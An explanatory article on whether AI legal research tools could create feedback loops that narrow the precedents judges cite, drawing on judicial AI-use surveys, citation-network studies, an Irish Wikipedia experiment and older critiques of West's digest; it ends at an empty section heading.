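# Feedback loops when AI search tools shape which precedents judges see and cite

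## How do AI tools come between judges and earlier decisions?

Courts in most countries settle new disputes partly by looking at how earlier courts settled similar ones. A judge who relies on an earlier decision cites it in the written judgment, where later judges can find it and cite it too. Judges have long needed help finding the relevant decisions among millions. Printed digests came first, followed by keyword databases. Since about 2023, there have also been AI tools that answer a legal question in prose and cite a handful of decisions in support.

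AI search tools may favour decisions that courts already cite often. If judges then cite the decisions these tools display, those decisions gain more citations and may rank higher in the next search. That would be a feedback loop, in which a tool's output changes the data that determine its later output. Over time, it could narrow the range of decisions judges rely on and cause old mistakes to be repeated.

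### What a precedent does

A precedent is an earlier court decision that a judge uses as a reason for deciding a later case. A court must follow a binding precedent, usually because a higher court set it. Other precedents are only persuasive. A judge in Ohio, for example, may cite an Oregon decision because its reasoning is good, but doesn't have to follow it. Citing either kind helps courts treat like cases alike and helps people predict how a court will rule. It also shows the losing party and any appeals court that the result rests on more than the judge's own preference.

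Common-law countries, such as England and the United States, treat the decisions of higher courts as law that lower courts must follow. Civil-law countries, such as France and Spain, start from written codes. A single decision there does not usually bind other courts, but a consistent line of decisions, known as settled case law, carries weight.

Commercial publishers run citators, services that record how later courts treated a decision, for example by following or overruling it. Citations between decisions form a citation network, in which each decision links to the earlier decisions it cites. Research software can use this network as data.

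### One question, from search box to judgment

American bankruptcy judges often have to decide whether to cancel a debtor's student loans. The statute allows this if repayment would cause "undue hardship" but does not define the phrase. In *Brunner* (1987), the federal court of appeals in New York approved a three-part test: whether the debtor could maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, whether the hardship is likely to last, and whether the debtor has made a good-faith effort to repay. Most other federal courts of appeals adopted this test, but the Eighth Circuit, which covers several Midwestern states, weighs all the circumstances instead. Where the court of appeals has adopted neither approach, bankruptcy judges can choose which to follow.

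The judge types a question as an ordinary sentence, and a retrieval tool selects and ranks past decisions in response. The tool can match words, so that "undue hardship" returns every text containing the phrase. It can also match meaning by turning each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers built so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and returning the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the query. Many systems combine the two methods. Any of these searches may return hundreds of results, far more than anyone will read.

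Ranking puts them in order. A formula gives every candidate a score, which can draw on closeness to the query, the level of the court, the date and the number of citations. Vendors do not generally publish their formulas, but a toy version is enough to show what is at stake:

score = similarity + *w* × log₁₀(1 + citations)

Here *w* is the weight the designer gives to citations. Suppose a famous decision has a similarity of 0.80 and 1,999 citations, and an obscure one has a similarity of 0.85 and nine citations. If *w* is zero, the obscure decision ranks first. If *w* is 0.05, the famous one scores about 0.97 and the obscure one 0.90. The order changes at a weight of only about 0.02.

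Giving citations some weight is reasonable because a decision that hundreds of judges have relied on is more likely to be sound, and to be good law, than one that nobody has cited. Popularity bias begins where a tool favours popular items more than their relevance justifies, and a formula alone can't identify that point. A tool can also favour popular decisions when its formula ignores citations. Later courts repeat the wording of a famous test and lawyers learn it, so a query that uses the phrase "minimal standard of living" will closely match *Brunner* and the decisions that follow it. A decision that weighed the same hardship in other words may be a weaker match.

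Older software stopped at a ranked list of decisions. Newer tools add retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer from documents that a search tool has just retrieved. The model receives the question and the top passages and produces a few paragraphs, with links to perhaps half a dozen decisions. Because the passages come from a real database, invented citations are less likely, but the model can still misstate what a court held. Its training may also bias which passages the answer emphasizes, because *Brunner* appears far more often than its rivals in the training text.

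A judge reads the tool's answer, opens two or three of the linked decisions and settles on a legal test. The judgment cites those decisions, and the citator records the citations, adding a few more links to the network. One federal judge surveyed for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) described using AI only for broad, open-ended questions, "to help steer me towards appropriate authority or precedent." The judge has the least prior knowledge on those questions to check the tool's selection against.

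Lawyers relied on intermediaries to find cases long before AI tools existed. In 1950, a lawyer found cases through headnotes, short summaries of a decision's legal point that an editor usually wrote, and the editor's choice of words affected what the lawyer found. AI tools do more of the sifting before a person reads anything, including the comparison between entries that readers of a printed digest had to make themselves.

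### Clerks, briefs and judges who never touch AI

A judge who avoids these tools can still rely on their output, because law clerks do much of the research in American chambers. Clerks, often recent graduates, read the filings, look up the law and draft memoranda for the judge. In a survey by Jaitley and colleagues, judges reported more AI research by others in their chambers (39.8%) than by themselves (30.0%). The true figure for staff may be higher, since several judges wrote that they did not know what their clerks used. Formal bans do not always prevent this. LawNext, a legal technology news site, quoted a judge from the same survey who prohibits AI in chambers but lets clerks use it for research on Westlaw, one of the two dominant American legal databases. In England and Wales, the official guidance on AI covers clerks, judicial assistants and legal advisers as well as judges, according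 to Local Government Lawyer's *Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issues refreshed guidance on use of AI*.

The other indirect route is through the parties' lawyers, who file briefs, written arguments that cite the precedents they want the court to follow. Judges often start their reading with these briefs. In Texas, the share of lawyers who use AI rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026, and legal research was the most common use, at 53%, according to the State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026).

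Briefs could also work against narrowing. A lawyer whose case looks weak under *Brunner* has a strong reason to find a decision that the other side's search missed and cite it to the judge. This preserves variety only if someone looks beyond the usual results. If both lawyers put similar questions to the same tool, and the clerk also uses it to check their work, three searches that look independent may return mostly the same few decisions. Many debtors with student loans also have no lawyer to look for other decisions.

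### The suspected loop

The loop has four links. Each is an empirical claim, and each can fail.

1. Citation counts affect ranking, or affect which decisions a language model prefers. This fails if a tool ranks by legal and factual fit alone, or if its designers correct for popularity.
2. Ranking affects what judges and their staff see. This fails if they read far down the list, or search in several ways and compare the results.
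3. What they see affects what they cite. This fails if judges would have cited the same decisions anyway, because a higher court's ruling binds them or because everyone in the field already knows the leading case.
4. New citations feed the next ranking. This fails if the tool never takes in fresh citation data, or if the new citations spread over so many decisions that no decision gains on the others.

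Each link in the feedback loop needs its own evidence. Proof that clerks open only the top three results, for instance, would not show whether citation counts put those results at the top. The loop also depends on how strong each link is. If doubling a decision's citations raises it by only one place in the results, and one place hardly changes who reads it, there will be almost no feedback.

The third link is especially doubtful in common-law courts. Where the court of appeals has adopted *Brunner*, a bankruptcy judge must apply it whatever the software displays, so the citation doesn't result from the tool's ranking. Tools can influence citations more when the law lets judges choose between persuasive precedents, between several binding decisions that make the same point, or between older and newer statements of a rule.

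### How many judges use AI for research

The best figures for the United States come from Jaitley and colleagues at Northwestern University, who worked with a sitting federal judge. They randomly selected 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges, in proportion to the number of judges on each of four types of court, and sent them a questionnaire in December 2025. The team knows of no earlier survey of AI use based on a random sample of federal judges, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*.

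Of the 502 judges, 112 replied. About 62% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. Westlaw's AI research features were the most widely used, with 38.4% having tried them and 13.4% using them weekly or daily. ChatGPT followed at 28.6%. Thirty percent said they used AI for legal research, the stage where judges find precedents. That was about twice the share for reviewing documents, the next most common task. Only 1.8% used AI to draft orders or opinions.

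Some of the survey answers are inconsistent. When asked about tasks, 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work", yet only 38.4% had said they never used any of the listed tools. Fifteen of the judges who ticked that box had earlier reported using at least one of the tools, three of them weekly. The researchers attribute this to oversight or infrequent use. They also did not define "AI", and they acknowledge that some judges may not count research features built into a familiar database. If so, the survey understates the kind of use that matters most for the feedback loop.

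The response rate of 22.3% is a more serious limit. The margin of error, about nine percentage points either way, covers only chance variation in sampling, not the possibility that the 390 judges who didn't reply differ from those who did. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply, or users may have stayed silent to avoid disclosure, and the data don't show which. If none of the silent judges had used AI, the share for the whole sample would be 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the 62% figure is less certain than the margin of error suggests. The survey is also weakest for court of appeals judges, whose decisions bind the courts below, because only six of them replied.

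Newer figures suggest wider use, but the evidence is weaker. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026) found that about half of the judges and law clerks surveyed in state and local courts used AI for legal research. The survey had only 116 respondents, not all of them judges or clerks, and Thomson Reuters sells Westlaw, a legal research service. Respondents mostly used public tools such as ChatGPT, and only a little over 10% said their court had built AI into its operations. Much of this use therefore involves tools that individuals picked up themselves and that no court chose or configured. LawNext's *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025) reports that a 2025 survey in the same series put AI use at 17%, but that question was about whether the court used generative AI, so the two figures can't show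 a trend.

The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) reports that judges in England and Wales now have Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant, on their official platform. It is unclear from access alone how many use it to look for precedents.

Brazil has surveyed its judges directly, though the data are ageing. In May 2024 the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the courts, wrote to every active judge, and 1,681 (9.1%) replied. According to the CNJ's *O uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro*, 49.4% had tried generative AI, whether at work or privately. But 75.5% never consulted it for case law, while only 2% never consulted the courts' own case-law pages. The questions about AI covered only generative tools, so the figures leave out the other kinds of AI system that Brazilian courts, like Chinese ones, build for themselves.

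Gutiérrez and Peralta (2025), in *Usos, percepciones y gobernanza de los sistemas de inteligencia artificial*, analysed three surveys of judges and court staff in Colombia, the largest with 3,152 replies. About a third of respondents had used AI in their work, and searching for case law was already the most common use in 2024, at 59%. Between 79% and 85% used free versions of the tools. Two of the surveys went to people taking a course on AI, who may have been more curious about it than their colleagues.

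## How concentrated was citation before AI?

A feedback loop from AI search tools would give a few decisions a growing share of all citations. But judges concentrated their citations on a few decisions long before they had these tools, so concentration today is weak evidence of a loop unless it is compared with concentration in the past.

Most of the measurements come from one common-law country, the United States, where Harvard Law School's Caselaw Access Project has put more than six million published decisions online in machine-readable form. These U.S. measurements mainly cover federal courts.

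### Two measures of concentration

The top-decile share is the fraction of all citations that goes to the most cited tenth of documents. If ten decisions receive 100 citations in total and the most cited one receives 40, the share is 40%. If all ten were cited equally often, it would be 10%.

The top decile's share of citations depends heavily on which documents the researcher counts. Suppose a database holds 1,000 decisions, of which only 100 have ever been cited. Among those 100, the top tenth might receive 40% of the citations. Among all 1,000, the top tenth consists of the 100 cited decisions, so its share is 100%. Top-decile shares from two studies are comparable only if both studies treat uncited decisions the same way.

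Economists use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Applied to citations, it is the sum of the squares of each decision's share. If courts cite four decisions 25 times each, every share is 0.25 and the index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If the citations split 70/10/10/10, the index is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally cited decisions that would produce the same score, which is four in the first case and just under two in the second, although courts cite four decisions in both.

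The index works best within a single legal question, such as which hardship test bankruptcy judges apply to student loans. Across a whole legal system it is always close to zero, because even a famous decision receives only a tiny fraction of several million citations.

### The skew in American case law

The clearest figures for the federal courts are a by-product of *AutoLAW* (Mahari, 2021), an attempt to build a research tool. Mahari searched 1.7 million federal opinions for passages that judges had quoted from earlier decisions. Matching the quotations to the original texts yielded 1.5 million different passages. The 5,000 most cited made up less than 0.5% of these passages but received 19% of all passage citations.

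Those 5,000 passages appeared about 560,000 times, or 112 times each on average. If that is 19% of the total, the remaining passages averaged fewer than two citations each, and the top tenth of all passages received roughly 27% to 54% of citations. The lower limit assumes that the rest of the top tenth were cited only as often as the average passage outside the 5,000, since they can't fall below that average. The upper limit follows because every passage in the data has at least one citation.

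Mahari counted passages, and one decision can contain several popular ones, so citations to whole decisions may be more concentrated than these figures suggest. The data also leave out citations without a quotation, which were nearly half of the 13.8 million Mahari found. A model that suggests precedents to lawyers was trained on the 5,000 passages and could suggest only those.

The US Supreme Court shows a similar skew on a smaller scale. *The authority of Supreme Court precedent* (Fowler and Jeon, 2008) maps 30,288 opinions and the 220,500 citations between them, an average of about seven per opinion. The typical decision is cited by only a few later cases, while a handful are cited by a great many. *Generative Dynamics of Supreme Court Citations* (Schmid, Chen and Desmarais, 2021) covers 10,020 cases from 1937 to 2015, with 112,939 citations among them. The average case received about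 11 citations, and the most cited received 230.

*The US Caselaw as a living system* (Fernandes, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) built a network of 5.08 million state and federal cases with 45.5 million citations. Its main analysis linked two cases whenever both cited the same earlier decision. A few cases had far more of these links than the rest, though the largest counts were rarer than a power law would predict. In a power law, each doubling of the count makes such cases rarer by the same factor. This result concerns shared sources, so it can't be compared directly with Mahari's 19%.

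The pattern may not be limited to common-law courts, since *Network Analysis in the Legal Domain* (2015) reports that earlier researchers found the Supreme Court results also held for 15,053 Dutch Supreme Court cases.

### Popularity, or something else?

Network researchers usually explain this kind of skew by preferential attachment, in which heavily cited documents gain new citations faster than rarely cited ones. A judge is more likely to come across a decision cited by 200 others than one cited by two, and may also treat the number as a sign of authority. Schmid and colleagues give an example from *Oregon v. Mitchell* (1970), a case about the voting age, in which an opinion relied on the landmark *Baker v. Carr* and noted that many later cases had followed it.

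Copying can produce the same effect even if nobody counts citations. In *Kansas v. Marsh* (2006), an opinion cited *Sochor*, a death-penalty case, for a phrase that *Sochor* had quoted from an older case, *Stringer*. The opinion then cited *Stringer* too. In Schmid and colleagues' model, the odds that a decision cites an older one rise more than sevenfold if it also cites an intermediate case that relies on the older one. A decision that many cases cite has more of these intermediate cases leading to it.

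Several rival explanations for the concentration of citations do not depend on already popular cases attracting more citations. The simplest is binding precedent. To test how much the court hierarchy shapes citation, Ash, Chiopris and colleagues (2026), in *Continuity and change in US legal tradition*, used an algorithm to group federal trial courts based only on how often they cited one another between 1990 and 2018. The groups matched the federal circuits, the regions that each court of appeals governs, almost perfectly. Trial judges cite their own circuit far more than others because its decisions bind them. A leading decision in a large circuit will therefore receive many citations whether or not anyone finds it persuasive.

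A decision can also attract citations because it states a clear rule. *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) declared segregated public schools unconstitutional but, as Fowler and Jeon point out, gave courts no legal standard to apply in later cases. *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the abortion decision that the Court overruled in 2022, did set a standard. Ten years after it was decided, *Roe* was more than twice as important in the citation network as *Brown* had been at the same age.

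A precedent can also be cited often because it applies to many areas of law. When the Supreme Court decided in 1980 that a living micro-organism could be patented, it cited *Perrin* (1979) for the principle that undefined words in a statute take their ordinary meaning. That principle is useful in almost any dispute about a statute, whether the subject is patents, taxes or immigration, so courts can cite *Perrin* across federal law.

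The precedents an opinion cites may give it an early advantage in attracting citations. *Common Law Evolution and Judicial Impact* (2017) compared the ages of the precedents that opinions cite and found one pattern far more often in highly influential opinions than in others. Ash and colleagues summarize that pattern as a mix of very old and very recent sources. The mix is fixed when the court issues the opinion, before anyone has cited it. It may still be a sign of something else, such as a judge who researches thoroughly or a case that raises an important new question.

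A skewed distribution can't show which explanation is right. The 70/10/10/10 split, for example, could arise in two ways. The leading decision might bind 70% of the judges who face the question, while the other three each bind 10%. Or all four decisions might be merely persuasive and equally good, but the leader happened to get a few early citations and later judges cited it because earlier ones had. Both cases produce the same citation counts and the same index of 0.52, but AI search could greatly strengthen the lead only in the second.

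### Attempts to separate the explanations

Researchers need more than the final counts to tell them apart. Schmid and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each of the Supreme Court's 66 annual terms from 1950 to 2015. Each model estimated the odds that a new decision would cite each available older one, accounting for the older decision's age, subject and author, whether the Court had overruled it, and the ideology of the justices behind it. In nearly every term, citations still favoured decisions that had already been cited often.

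This is the best direct evidence for preferential attachment in a common-law court, but the test was narrow. With the setting the researchers chose, their popularity measure counts how many decisions have received at least one citation. It can show that new citations tend to avoid decisions nobody has cited yet, but not that a decision with 200 citations has an advantage over one with 20, which a runaway lead would require. The model also didn't include a measure of how clear or well reasoned an opinion was. Schmid and colleagues themselves regard a citation as a sign that the Court both knows a decision and considers it authoritative.

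Fowler's work gives some support to the view that heavy citation reflects real importance. Fowler, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *Network Analysis and the Law*, used citation patterns to score the legal importance of 26,681 Supreme Court opinions at any given time. Fowler and Jeon then used two scores. A decision has a high authority score if decisions with high hub scores cite it, and a high hub score if it cites decisions with high authority scores. Each score depends on the other, so a computer solves for both together. A citation therefore counts for more when it comes from an opinion that itself cites important decisions.

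The ten decisions with the highest authority scores all appeared on at least one of three lists of landmark cases compiled by legal experts. One of the ten was *Speiser v. Randall*, a 1958 free-speech case. A leading reference guide left it out in 1979 and included it by 1997, but citations from before 1979 were already enough to put it in the top ten.

Still, the experts' lists are not an independent check on quality, because experts learn which cases matter partly by reading judgments, where they repeatedly see the most cited decisions. One would expect the lists and the scores to agree if courts cite important decisions, but also if frequent citation makes decisions look important.

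Ash and colleagues used citations to sort federal opinions into communities, groups of decisions that cite one another much more than they cite other decisions. Communities that many different courts took up early tended to last longer, and this mattered more than whether an influential court had started them. An early lead may have helped those communities last, or they may have spread early because they answered a common question well.

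### Leading cases used to fade

Supreme Court decisions eventually lose authority, whereas the oldest leaders would stay on top if popularity only fed on itself. Fowler and Jeon recalculated every decision's authority score year by year, using only the citations that existed at the time. Decisions took about 25 to 27 years on average to reach their peak and then declined. Those on an expert list of important cases declined more slowly, losing 27% of their peak score after ten years and 53% after thirty, compared with 36% and 69% for other decisions.

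The top-ranked decisions also changed over time. Contract and corporation cases led in the mid-nineteenth century, interstate commerce cases had replaced them by the 1880s, and free-speech cases led by 2000. Much of this turnover came from changes in the disputes that reached the Court, so it doesn't prove that judges readily swap one precedent for another on the same question, though they sometimes do. For example, a 1936 decision against confessions obtained by torture was the leading authority on police interrogation until *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) laid down a clear rule, and the older decision's score then fell.

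Overruling also shifts citations to newer decisions, but slowly. Decisions the Supreme Court overruled had an average authority score of 0.016 at the time, four times the average for other decisions. Their scores did not drop at once, probably because the Court kept citing the old case alongside the new one while it worked out the new rule. The average overruling decision took about ten years to become more important than the one it replaced.

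Legislatures can change what judges cite by passing a statute, even if no court changes its view of the law. Ash and colleagues studied this in a network of 760,000 federal opinions and 8.3 million citations from 1790 to 2024. For 18 communities in the network, they identified the statute that judges cited most and the year it became law. They compared each community with others whose main statute was enacted more than 20 years earlier or later. Fifteen years after enactment, the share of citations going to statutes had risen by about six percentage points more than in the comparison group. About ten years after enactment, the average age of the precedents that judges cited within the community had also fallen by roughly two years relative to the comparison group.

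Citation habits in American law were strong before AI, but they could change. A shift of two years is modest, since some of these lines of precedent have lasted for more than a century. But the two groups had moved in parallel before the statutes, which makes it more likely that the statutes caused the shift.

### Two centuries of growing inertia

Leaders can come and go while new decisions break with the past less and less often. Ash and colleagues discuss a closely related study that looked for this change, using 3,976,542 American opinions from 1800 to 2000. It borrowed a measure from research on scientific papers, the disruption index, which records whether later decisions cite a case instead of the precedents it relied on or together with them:

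D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later decisions that cite the case but none of the precedents it cites. B is the number that cite both the case and at least one of those precedents. R is the number that cite at least one of the precedents but not the case. If F is 50, B is 20 and R is 30, the score is (50 − 20) / 100 = 0.30. A score of 1 means later courts cite the case and never its precedents, and a score of −1 means they always cite it with at least one of them.

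*Brown v. Board of Education* scores 0.33, while *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896) scores 0.03. *Plessy* had allowed racial segregation under the phrase "separate but equal", which *Brown* rejected. Courts that relied on *Brown* often had no reason to cite the earlier cases it relied on. *Plessy* did far less to displace its own precedents, despite its enormous social effect. The index measures a change in citation paths, not whether a decision was right or how many lives it affected.

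Average disruption declined over the two centuries, most sharply in the nineteenth century. The study proposed two causes. One is an overload of precedent. American case law has grown faster than the population, and judges who can't read it all may fall back on well-known authorities. The other is polarization within the courts, which could slow the spread of new rulings if judges are reluctant to adopt the other camp's decisions. High courts were an exception, which fits their power to overrule their own precedents, which trial courts have to work within.

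Part of the nineteenth-century fall may simply have occurred because early American courts rarely cited their own past decisions. *Distance Measures for Dynamic Citation Networks* (2009) describes a "loading phase" in which the Supreme Court at first drew on legal concepts from elsewhere and gradually built up a stock of its own cases to cite. According to Fowler and Jeon, hardly any decisions in the Court's eighteenth-century reports cited a precedent, but by 1900 about 90% did.

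This affects the index because an opinion that cites no precedents must have B and R of zero, so it scores a perfect 1 as soon as any later court cites it. The more precedents an opinion cites, the more likely a later decision is to cite at least one of them too, which lowers the score. Average disruption could therefore fall because judges began citing more precedents, even if they were just as willing as before to change the law.

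The disruption index also doesn't measure concentration. Courts could spread their citations evenly over thousands of old decisions and still score low on disruption, as long as they kept citing new cases together with the cases those relied on. A falling score suggests inertia, while narrowing would show up as a rising share of citations going to the top decile of cases. AI search could affect either one without affecting the other.

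AI did not start the long decline, which was steepest when lawyers worked from printed books. The data end in 2000, more than two decades before AI research tools reached the courts, so the study can't show whether those tools have sped up or slowed the decline. If overload is a real cause, a tool that reliably found good but obscure decisions could reverse part of the decline. A fair test would compare citations since about 2023 with what the earlier trend predicts, separately for high courts and lower courts because their trends already differed.

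## Does what judges are shown change what they cite?

Judges might have cited the same decisions without a search tool, so an overlap between its results and their citations is weak evidence that the tool influenced them. To test whether what judges are shown changes what they cite, researchers have to make some decisions easier to find than others, for reasons unrelated to their merits, and then compare how often judges cite each group.

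One team has done this in working courts, using Wikipedia articles instead of an AI tool.

### Seventy-seven articles on Wikipedia

*User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (Thompson, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial on the Irish courts. Ireland suited the trial because it is a common-law country and Wikipedia then had fewer than ten articles on Irish cases.

Law students and teachers wrote 154 articles, each summarizing one Irish Supreme Court decision. The researchers had sorted the decisions into 77 pairs. The two decisions in each pair came from the same year and area of law and had similar numbers of citations and press mentions, but covered different topics. The researchers randomly chose one article from each pair to publish on Wikipedia and left the other unpublished. Seven articles went up in April 2019, four in October 2019 and 66 in May 2020. The researchers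 counted more than 7,200 citations in total. They stopped counting at the end of 2020, so most of the published articles had only about seven months to have any effect.

The pandemic cut the number of cases that Irish courts decided in 2020, so a plain before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. The researchers compared two changes instead:

effect = (change for published decisions) − (change for withheld decisions)

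In the High Court, for example, monthly citations per decision fell by 0.130 for the withheld decisions after the articles went up, but by only 0.001 for the published decisions. The estimated effect is the difference, 0.129.

| Court | Effect on monthly citations per decision | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All courts | +0.122 | 0.074 |
| High Court | +0.129 | below 0.001 |
| Court of Appeal | −0.003 | 0.885 |
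| Supreme Court | −0.005 | 0.931 |

Across all courts, the effect is a rise of about 23% over the previous year's average of 0.52 citations a month. This is only marginally significant, since chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time if the articles had no effect. MIT CSAIL's press release, *How Wikipedia influences judicial behavior*, overstates the result by calling the overall increase statistically significant.

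The High Court result is much firmer. The previous average there was 0.193 citations a month, so the effect is about 66%, and it held when the researchers left out each pair of decisions in turn. But the absolute numbers are small. Over the months each of the 77 articles was online, the effect adds up to roughly 85 extra High Court citations. The articles seem to have worked mainly by preventing a decline in citations. In a simpler version of the model, decisions with published articles gained 0.042 citations a month, while those whose articles were withheld lost 0.089.

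The two appellate courts showed no detectable effect, and a further test found that the difference between them and the High Court was statistically significant. Thompson and colleagues suspect that workload explains the difference. High Court judges must hear witnesses and establish the facts before they apply the law, and their court had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments, compared with one for every 26 in the appellate courts. This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody assigned workloads at random. A difference in binding force can't be the whole explanation, since Supreme Court decisions bind the Court of Appeal as well as the High Court.

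Publicity changed how often High Court judges cited the 77 decisions, even though all of them were binding on that court. This is probably because judges can often choose between several binding decisions on the same point. Binding precedent therefore doesn't rule out the loop's third link.

The kinds of citation that increased fit this explanation. The legal database that supplied the data labels a citation positive if the judge relies on the decision, negative if the judge distinguishes it, and neutral if the judge mentions it to describe the general law. Neutral citations made up 0.108 of the 0.129 increase. Positive citations rose by only 0.017 a month, although that was an 85% increase. So most of the extra citations were in the background part of the judgment, where one authority can easily replace another. The researchers didn't measure whether any case came out differently.

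### Borrowed wording, and who did the borrowing

A judge might use Wikipedia only to find a decision and then read the original, in which case the quality of the summary would hardly matter. To check, the researchers compared the wording of later judgments with that of the summaries. They turned each text into a list of word frequencies, gave less weight to words that appear everywhere, and calculated how closely the lists matched on a scale from 0 to 1. They had also written summaries of the withheld decisions, and because no judge could have seen those summaries, they could use them to estimate how much similarity would arise anyway.

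Judgments that cited a published decision moved closer to its summary, by 0.009 to 0.015 more on a similarity score than in the withheld group. The result was similar after the researchers removed direct quotations from the summaries, which suggests that the similarity came from the students' own phrasing and not only from famous lines in the original decisions. But the evidence is weaker than for High Court citations. Some versions of the test were not significant even at the loose 10% level, and the score can't show how many sentences anyone borrowed.

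Among the published articles, those with more page views covered decisions that were cited more often. Reading the articles may have led to the citations, but the researchers couldn't randomize page views, and a live legal controversy could also have sent people both to Wikipedia and to court.

The articles could have reached judgments by several routes. A judge or an assistant might search for a case name and read the Wikipedia extract beside the results. MIT CSAIL gives the example of an overworked judge who looks up decisions from one side's brief, confirms on Wikipedia that they are similar to the current case, and paraphrases the entries in the draft opinion. Here the judge already knows that the decisions exist, and the summary affects which of them appear in the opinion. Lawyers might also have found the decisions on Wikipedia and cited them in their briefs, or journalists might have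 used the articles in press reports that lawyers or judges then read.

Thompson and colleagues had no access to the lawyers' filings, so they looked for indirect signs of who had used Wikipedia. They argue that if only lawyers had used it, it should have influenced both sides' arguments and increased negative citations as well as positive ones. Positive citations increased but negative ones did not clearly change, and they concluded that some of the effect came directly from judges or their staff.

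That inference is weak. Negative citations were rare from the start, averaging 0.42 per decision compared with 3.0 positive and 22 neutral ones, so even a large proportional rise would have added almost nothing to the monthly count. The difference between the positive and negative effects was also only marginally significant (p = 0.083). The experiment provides good evidence that the articles influenced High Court judgments, but little evidence about who read them.

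### How much do judges take from the briefs?

American appeals courts often cite cases that the parties' briefs did not, so AI search could affect their citations through the courts' own research as well as through lawyers. *Citation Stickiness* (Bennardo and Chew, 2019) traced the citations in 325 published opinions from early 2017, 25 from each of the thirteen federal courts of appeals. Of the 7,552 cases cited in those opinions, 51% had not appeared in any party's brief.

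The overlap was even smaller in the other direction. The briefs cited 23,479 cases, and only 16% of them appeared in the opinion. When both sides had cited the same case, the court still left it out 62% of the time. Opinions varied widely. In one environmental appeal, the court cited 33 cases, 31 of which neither party had mentioned, while in nine other opinions, the court cited only cases from the briefs.

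The 51% probably came mostly from the courts' own research, where a search tool in chambers could have the most influence. The parties may still have helped with the legal questions behind those citations, because many cases state the same rule and a court may cite one while the parties cite another. Opinions with the most citations took a smaller share from the briefs (45%) than opinions with the fewest (60%), which could mean that judges who do more of their own research also cite more of what they find. Lawyers and courts may also use different databases, whose top results overlap little.

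Interchangeable cases still matter to the feedback loop. If ten decisions state the same standard of review, a judge loses nothing by citing whichever one the software lists first. Thousands of such choices could give one decision far more citations than the others without changing the result of any appeal. The harm would come later, if lawyers and judges began to treat that decision's wording as the authoritative version of the rule and stopped reading the other nine.

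Court staff had long done much of this research. Bennardo and Chew cite Thomas Marvell's study of a northern state's supreme court in the early 1970s. Several law clerks there told Marvell that they hardly used the briefs or used them only as a starting point. He found that 48% of the authorities in the court's opinions had come up in the parties' briefs or arguments, almost the same figure as in 2017. Bennardo and Chew infer that the move from books to databases had little effect on how closely courts follow the briefs.

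The match means less than it seems to, because the two studies covered different kinds of court, and Marvell counted all legal authorities while Bennardo and Chew counted only cases. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit appears in both studies. The share of its citations that came from the briefs was 55% in Marvell's sample and 49% in 2017, but those figures come from only 30 and 25 appeals, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

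### An older worry about digests

Lawyers were asking whether research tools narrow the law decades before language models existed. Their main target was the digest published by West, the company behind Westlaw. West's editors divide each decision into points of law and file each point under a numbered topic and subtopic, known as a key number. A lawyer with a question about custody looks up the right heading and finds summaries of cases from across the country. The system has organized American case law for more than a century.

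In *Why Do We Tell the Same Stories?* (1989), Stefancic and Delgado argued that indexing tools make legal research easier but confine it to existing categories, so researchers rarely come across a truly new legal idea and find reform "difficult even to imagine". They called this the triple helix dilemma, after the three main systems they examined: West's digest, the Library of Congress subject headings and the indexes to legal journals. Like DNA, these systems copy existing ideas into the next generation.

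The mechanism differs from popularity bias because a digest can steer readers towards a heading even when it gives famous and obscure cases equal space under it. An argument that combines two fields of law, or that rests on a harm for which the editors had no category, has no obvious place in the scheme. Lawyers then describe their clients' problems in the index's terms, judges answer in the same terms, and the editors file the new decisions under the old headings.

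Stefancic and Delgado's argument was theoretical, and they didn't measure citations. An index may also reflect how lawyers already thought about a subject, which would make it more a result of convention than a cause of it.

Databases seemed to reduce researchers' dependence on editors' categories, because anyone could now search the full text of decisions in their own words. In *Electronically Manufactured Law*, Kuh (2008) compared print and electronic research. People searching electronically rely less on key numbers to identify relevant theories and cases, read cases less through the editor's headings, and see more case texts, including different ones. Drawing on psychological research about labels and categories, Kuh predicted that lawyers would frame similar facts under a wider range of legal theories and bring more marginal arguments, which Kuh called "tilting at windmills". Both changes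 would give judges more theories and arguments to choose from.

These were predictions, but Kuh also gave a possible example of electronic search hiding relevant law. In *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled on whether a state could execute someone for raping a child. Neither the parties nor the Court noticed that military law authorized the death penalty for that crime until a blogger wrote about it. Kuh suggested that researchers may have come to rely on a database labelled "All Federal Cases", which didn't include military cases. The Court refused to rehear the case and stated in a new footnote that the military penalty did not affect its reasoning.

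In federal appeals from 1957, the parties' citations agreed less with the court's than in appeals from 1987 or 2017. This counts against the critique that digests led everybody to the same cases, since agreement should then have been highest in the age of print. It is only a rough check, though, because lawyers and judges could have drawn on the same narrow set of cases and still picked different ones.

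The old categories are still in use. Harker (2021), in *Invisible Hands and the Triple (Quadruple?) Helix Dilemma*, points out that Westlaw's search algorithm uses the key numbers and headnotes as inputs, and adds algorithms as a fourth strand to the original three systems. A lawyer who types a plain question may never see a digest heading, even though headings that editors devised long ago still affect the results. With the printed digest, lawyers could at least see the categories and criticize them.

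### From Wikipedia to AI tools

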